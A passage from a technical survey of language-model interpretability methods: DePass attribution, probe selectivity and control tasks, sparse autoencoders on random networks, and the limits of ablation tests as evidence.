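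DePass needs an extra rule for neurons. It calculates how much each part of the activation vector contributes to a neuron's input, then divides the neuron's output among the parts in proportion to the exponentials of these contributions. The parts therefore add up to the original activation vector at every layer.

Individual shares can be wrong even when their total is exact. Suppose two parts contribute 3 and −2 to a ReLU neuron, so that its value is 1. DePass assigns about 0.993 to the first part and 0.007 to the second. But without the second part, the neuron's value would have been 3, so the second part lowered it by 2. Freezing the neuron hides the interaction that, as discussed earlier, makes superposed inputs hard to separate.

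DePass still gave useful results. Hong and colleagues added false information to questions and used DePass to find the words that most activated a probe for untruthfulness. Llama-2 7B answered 57.5% of factual questions correctly without the added information and 10.2% with it. Hiding the words that DePass picked raised the score from 10.2% to 43.1%, compared with 25.7% for an earlier method that hid the same number of words. On a second dataset, the earlier method did better for two of the six models.

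### Readable but unused

Even a perfect readout can't show that the network uses the information recovered. A linear probe can almost always recover just as much after an activation vector is multiplied by a random square matrix, because such a matrix almost always has an inverse. A random layer with a nonlinearity may lose some information, but it can also make new functions readable that no one trained it to compute, as we saw with pairwise ANDs.

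A powerful probe adds to the problem because it may itself compute the property. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks to detect this. They trained probes to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

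| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was not meaningfully better at the real task, but it was far better at memorising. Selectivity can also change how layers compare. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second. Its higher accuracy on the first layer may only reflect that the word is easier to identify there.

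Barez and colleagues treat high selectivity as evidence that the activations encode the property, and say that low selectivity leaves the question open. But selectivity also depends on the control labels. Random labels assigned to words are still a function of word identity, which the activations contain. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a whole language model as a probe by prompting it, and this method scored 74% on a control task. It ranked as the least selective method, while the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

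A good control therefore has to match the shortcut researchers are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying in an activation vector from a chain of thought will succeed. Vectors from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One control shuffles the labels among vectors from the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

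### Random networks and random directions

Heap and colleagues ran a similar test on sparse autoencoders. They trained them on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described what activated each latent, and the researchers scored how well the description identified the tokens where the latent was active. The scores for the random and trained networks were often similar, especially in the larger models. When the researchers gave the trained model random noise that differed each time the same word appeared, the scores fell to about chance.

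Random networks can give interpretable latents because language is already sparse. If an input vector is a sum of a few directions, Dz, then multiplying it by random weights W gives (WD)z, which changes the directions but keeps the same few signals active. In toy experiments, random nonlinear layers also seemed to preserve this structure, and perhaps to strengthen it.

The latents in random networks tended to respond to one word, such as "trainers" or "papers". In trained networks, latents from later layers responded to a wider range of words, and some of these latents still had accurate descriptions. A high average score is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the results of learned computation, although measures of how abstract the latents are might provide some evidence.

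Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained model and restricted the autoencoder. In one version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. This version explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for a fully trained autoencoder. It scored 0.87 for interpretability, while the fully trained one scored 0.90. On a test that edits facts, such as changing the country of Paris without changing its language, they scored 0.73 and 0.72 respectively.

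However, a cosine limit of 0.8 still lets the directions learn a lot. A direction within this limit can have a cosine of 0.6 with a true feature, while a random direction in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with it. A stricter version with fixed directions is a better random baseline. It explained only 58% of the variance and scored 0.57–0.62 on editing, but matched the fully trained version when a probe used one latent. These results suggest that learned directions matter for reconstruction and editing, and that single-latent probing can't be used to tell whether an autoencoder learned them.

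### Changing the signal

To find out whether a network uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and watch the output. Shi and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Gurnee and colleagues, who found neurons that detect French text. Deleting one such neuron increased the prediction loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion. Researchers could therefore tell little from a neuron's reliable detection of French about how much the larger model depended on it.

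Interventions can also mislead. In GPT-2, deleting a single autoencoder latent could raise the model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, by 17%. Delisle and Tan found that in four models, most of the damage from deleting such latents came from disrupting the way they cancel each other out. Removing only the part of a latent outside the dominant direction caused 88–100% of the usual damage. The damage therefore reflected a property of the autoencoder's solution more than the importance of a feature in the model.

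A multiplexed network would allow a cleaner test. Experimenters could apply a readout method without giving it the codes, use it to find the part of an activation vector that belongs to one channel, and replace that part with one from another mixture. If the method has found the correct part, that channel's answer should change to match the new input and the other answers should stay the same. Nobody seems to have published this test for sparse autoencoders.
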